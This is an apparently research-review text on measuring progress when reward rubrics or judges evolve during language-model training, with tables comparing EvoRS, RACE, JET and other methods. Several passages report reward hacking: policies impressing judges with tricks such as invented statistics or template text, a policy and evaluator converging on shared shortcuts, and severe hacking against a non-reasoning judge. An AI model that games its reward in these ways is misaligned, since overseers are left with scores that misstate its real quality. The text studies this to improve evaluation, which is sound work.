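This change can only lower rewards. Suppose the base score averages 0.80 for both clean and faulty responses, and the guard halves the reward for a fifth of the responses. The average falls to 0.72 although the policy hasn't changed. If the policy then stops producing template text, the average returns to 0.80, and the improvement doesn't appear as a net gain in the log.

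The wording of a rubric change doesn't reliably predict its effect on the average score. One revision of the roleplay rubric gave less credit for padding and unsupported detail, yet the average score on the replayed responses rose from 0.631 to 0.639. In principle, a team could use the shift at each replay to put scores from the whole run on one scale. But by default the system selects three quarters of the replayed prompts because their scores are low, high or widely spread, so the average shift may be different on ordinary prompts.

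Li and colleagues evaluated the final policies with three judges that had no part in training. The judges didn't see which method produced a response or what reward the response received. The table compares EvoRS with the starting model and with a policy trained on fixed rubrics for each prompt.

| Judge | Writing: start | Writing: fixed rubrics | Writing: EvoRS | Roleplay: start | Roleplay: fixed rubrics | Roleplay: EvoRS |
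|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 49.8 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.6 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 63.4 |

Every judge scored EvoRS highest on both tasks, including against three other methods. But the judges' absolute scores for the same EvoRS writing differ by almost 14 points, far more than any judge's estimate of the improvement. Their scores also conflict on whether fixed rubrics helped. On roleplay, DeepSeek scored the fixed-rubric policy 1.6 points above the starting model, while GLM scored it 4.1 points below.

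The evidence for EvoRS is much stronger on roleplay than on writing. It scored higher than the fixed-rubric policy in 145 of 194 roleplay simulations. On writing, it scored higher on 502 prompts and lower on 463, which is only 1.3 standard errors from an even split. These figures don't account for chance differences between training runs.

Another experiment used EvoRS's final reward system from the first step of training. The resulting policy averaged 60.6 on roleplay, compared with 65.7 for the full method and 60.9 for the starting model. A reward system from late in training can therefore be a poor training signal for an early policy. It might also be inaccurate for scoring early policies, but this experiment doesn't test that.

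### Testing the rubrics apart from the policy

In RACE, one model, Qwen3-8B, both answers prompts and writes the rubrics. A smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies them. When the responses to a prompt vary but their scores barely do, RACE treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Once high, nearly identical scores become common, it stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer on these saved pairs. A new rubric earns

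m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1,

where m is the score of the response that the old rubric ranked higher, minus the score of the other. If the old rubric separated the pair by 0.02 and the new one separates it by 0.04, the new rubric earns 0.8. If it reverses their order, it earns a negative reward. The old rubric thus decides which response counts as better, even when it could hardly tell them apart. If it chose wrongly, this step rewards a new rubric for making the same mistake more decisively. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts unless something outside the loop corrects them.

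Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics on public datasets of responses in which the better answer is known. They compared RACE with *EvoLM* (2026), which alternates between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule.

| Frozen judge applying the rubrics | JudgeBench: EvoLM | JudgeBench: RACE | RewardBench 2: EvoLM | RewardBench 2: RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2% | 35.0% | 46.0% | 49.2% |
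| GPT-5.4 | 57.9% | 62.2% | 63.4% | 65.7% |

RACE's rubrics scored 2 to 4 points higher with either judge. Replacing the small judge with GPT-5.4 added at least 16 points with the same rubrics. A rubric's accuracy therefore depends on the judge as well as the rubric, and a team that upgrades its judge during a run could mistake the gain for better rubrics.

Higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee a better policy, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also found. An ordinary reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained against it averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. The RACE policy averaged 73.0 and the EvoLM policy 71.3. The RACE figures come from three runs and the comparison figures come from earlier reports, so differences in set-up may explain some of the 1.7-point gap between RACE and EvoLM.

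*J-Zero* (2026), which also trains the judge with the policy, tested the judge from every iteration on a fixed benchmark. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, so adapting to the policy didn't make it less accurate in general, but these scores don't measure the policy's progress.

### Gains that stay inside the training loop

Even a fixed reward can give a misleading curve if it covers only the training problems. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a reward based on the share of unit tests each program passed. One run used only this reward, while the other also trained the model to choose the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. Both kinds of training updated the same adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stayed frozen.

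The training set had 311 short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark. The researchers tested on 100 held-out MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems. The table gives the average share of attempts that passed every test.

| Checkpoint | Training problems | HumanEval | Held-out MBPP | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Not measured | 79.6% | 63.4% | 0 |
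| Tests only, iteration 4 | 64.9% | 81.6% | 63.8% | 0.0023 |
| Tests only, iteration 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 63.6% | 0.0024 |
| Joint training, iteration 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 63.8% | 0.0003 |
| Joint training, iteration 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 62.8% | 0.0822 |
| Joint training, iteration 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 63.2% | 0.0957 |

From iteration 1 to iteration 6, joint training raised the pass rate on training problems by 10 points, while the HumanEval score fell by 2.4 points and the held-out MBPP score hardly changed. The tests-only run also lost its HumanEval gain between iterations 4 and 5, while its training pass rate rose.

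The 2.4-point fall on HumanEval amounts to about four problems, and the researchers ran each condition once, so the harm to performance is uncertain. The drift is much clearer. By iteration 5, the joint run's KL divergence was 34 times that of the tests-only run. The joint run's average solution shrank from 185 tokens at iteration 1 to 95, while the tests-only run's stayed near 180. But the joint run also made more updates, and Batjargal and Tomuro didn't compare the two at equal numbers of them. They also gave repair twenty times the weight of comparison, so a different mixture might behave differently.

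### Two judges, identical behaviour

In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) had two judges score the same behaviour, as in a cross-score table. The behaviour came from shopping agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop that calculates a true reward for each purchase. The researchers improved an agent by rewriting the program that controls it, without changing the language model's weights.

One judge used a fixed rubric, and the other was a program that an AI coding model had revised over 20 rounds to predict the true rewards of 500 clothing purchases. This evolved judge was then frozen and used to guide the agent's development on other products, with the true rewards hidden. In one case, the agent bought a rug that matched the request except for its size. The fixed judge scored the purchase 0.32, while the evolved judge scored it 0.83, which was the true reward.

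For a larger comparison, both judges scored 500 shopping attempts by each of two agents. One agent had developed under the fixed judge and the other under the evolved judge. The errors that Teng and colleagues report imply these average scores:

| | Fixed judge | Evolved judge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developed under the fixed judge | 0.531 | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| Agent developed under the evolved judge | 0.508 | 0.688 | 0.737 |

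Scoring each agent only with its own judge would make the second agent seem better by 0.157. Changing the judge on the first agent's attempts accounts for 0.141 of this, and changing the agent under the evolved judge accounts for only 0.016. The true gain was 0.035. The fixed judge ranked the two agents in the wrong order, so rescoring both with that older judge would have shown a decline.

The evolved judge was not better on every kind of attempt. The next table shows the average size of each judge's error on attempts by the agent developed under the evolved judge.

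| True outcome | Attempts | Fixed judge | Evolved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Partial success | 287 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Complete success | 198 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The evolved judge was more accurate on partial and complete successes, which made up nearly all the attempts, but it scored complete failures far too high. The same was true for the other agent. A team that used the evolved judge to track an agent from its first attempts, when it mostly fails, might therefore underestimate its early progress.

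### Following a whole run

EvoRS and RACE mainly compare final policies. These comparisons show which method ended up ahead, but not when the policy improved or whether revising the reward helped. Comparing scores over the course of training requires evaluating every checkpoint with the same measure, separate from the reward used in training.

JET provides one, because WebShop's true reward was available for analysis afterwards. Teng and colleagues plot that reward for each of 40 rounds, averaged over five runs. In runs that started from a basic agent, the average reached 0.78 with the evolved judge and 0.70 with the fixed one. But a second series of five runs, with the same tasks and search procedure, reached only 0.70 with an evolved judge, so the size of the evolved judge's advantage is uncertain.

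*RARE* (2026) isolated the effect of a single rubric revision. It trained two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric, and kept both rubrics fixed for 20 steps. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 scored both copies on the full test set using fixed criteria. The lead of the copy trained with the revised rubric grew from 0.12 points at step 5 to 0.79 at step 20. This is direct evidence that the revision helped, at least over 20 steps and by GPT-5.4's scores.

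*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) scores policies throughout training with both their training judge and a separate, stronger judge. All the policies eventually earned nearly the maximum training reward, so that reward alone would not have distinguished them. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores also rose, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the training judge did not reason first, the stronger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking.

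EvoRS also tracks one kind of failure with a curve that can be compared across training. Before comparing methods, Li and colleagues drew up a fixed list of tricks that might impress a judge, such as invented statistics, and had a model look for them throughout training. In the final writing evaluation, the tricks appeared in 6.5% of EvoRS's responses, 14.7% of the fixed-rubric policy's and 7.7% of the starting model's. But the list came from the starting model's responses, so this check would miss a trick that emerged only during training.

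### When tests can replace judges

A computer can check the results of programs, puzzles with known answers and some simulated tasks. Like win rates, these results are comparable across a run only if the conditions, including the tests and time limits, stay the same.

Comparing checkpoints also requires checking the same part of the output each time. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Chen and colleagues report a score of about 39 for an EvoLM-style policy, apparently with the program checking the model's reasoning as well as its answer. When they checked only final answers, EvoLM scored 77.6. Switching from the first method to the second between checkpoints would look like a huge improvement in the policy.

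An evolved judge can sometimes match the true score exactly. In JET's second task, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the judge did this by learning to calculate the overlap from the visible positions. The final policies still covered only 67% or 77% of the target on average, depending on the starting policy, so the remaining problem was finding better policies.

Writing and roleplay have no complete test of this kind, though a program can measure some aspects. In the EvoRS roleplay evaluation, the rate of repeated sentences fell from 7.0% for the starting model to 1.1% for EvoRS, and rose to 15.8% for the fixed-rubric policy. This rate can be compared across checkpoints, but a policy can avoid repetition and still write a dull scene. To track overall quality, a team needs people or outside judges, which have the weaknesses already described.
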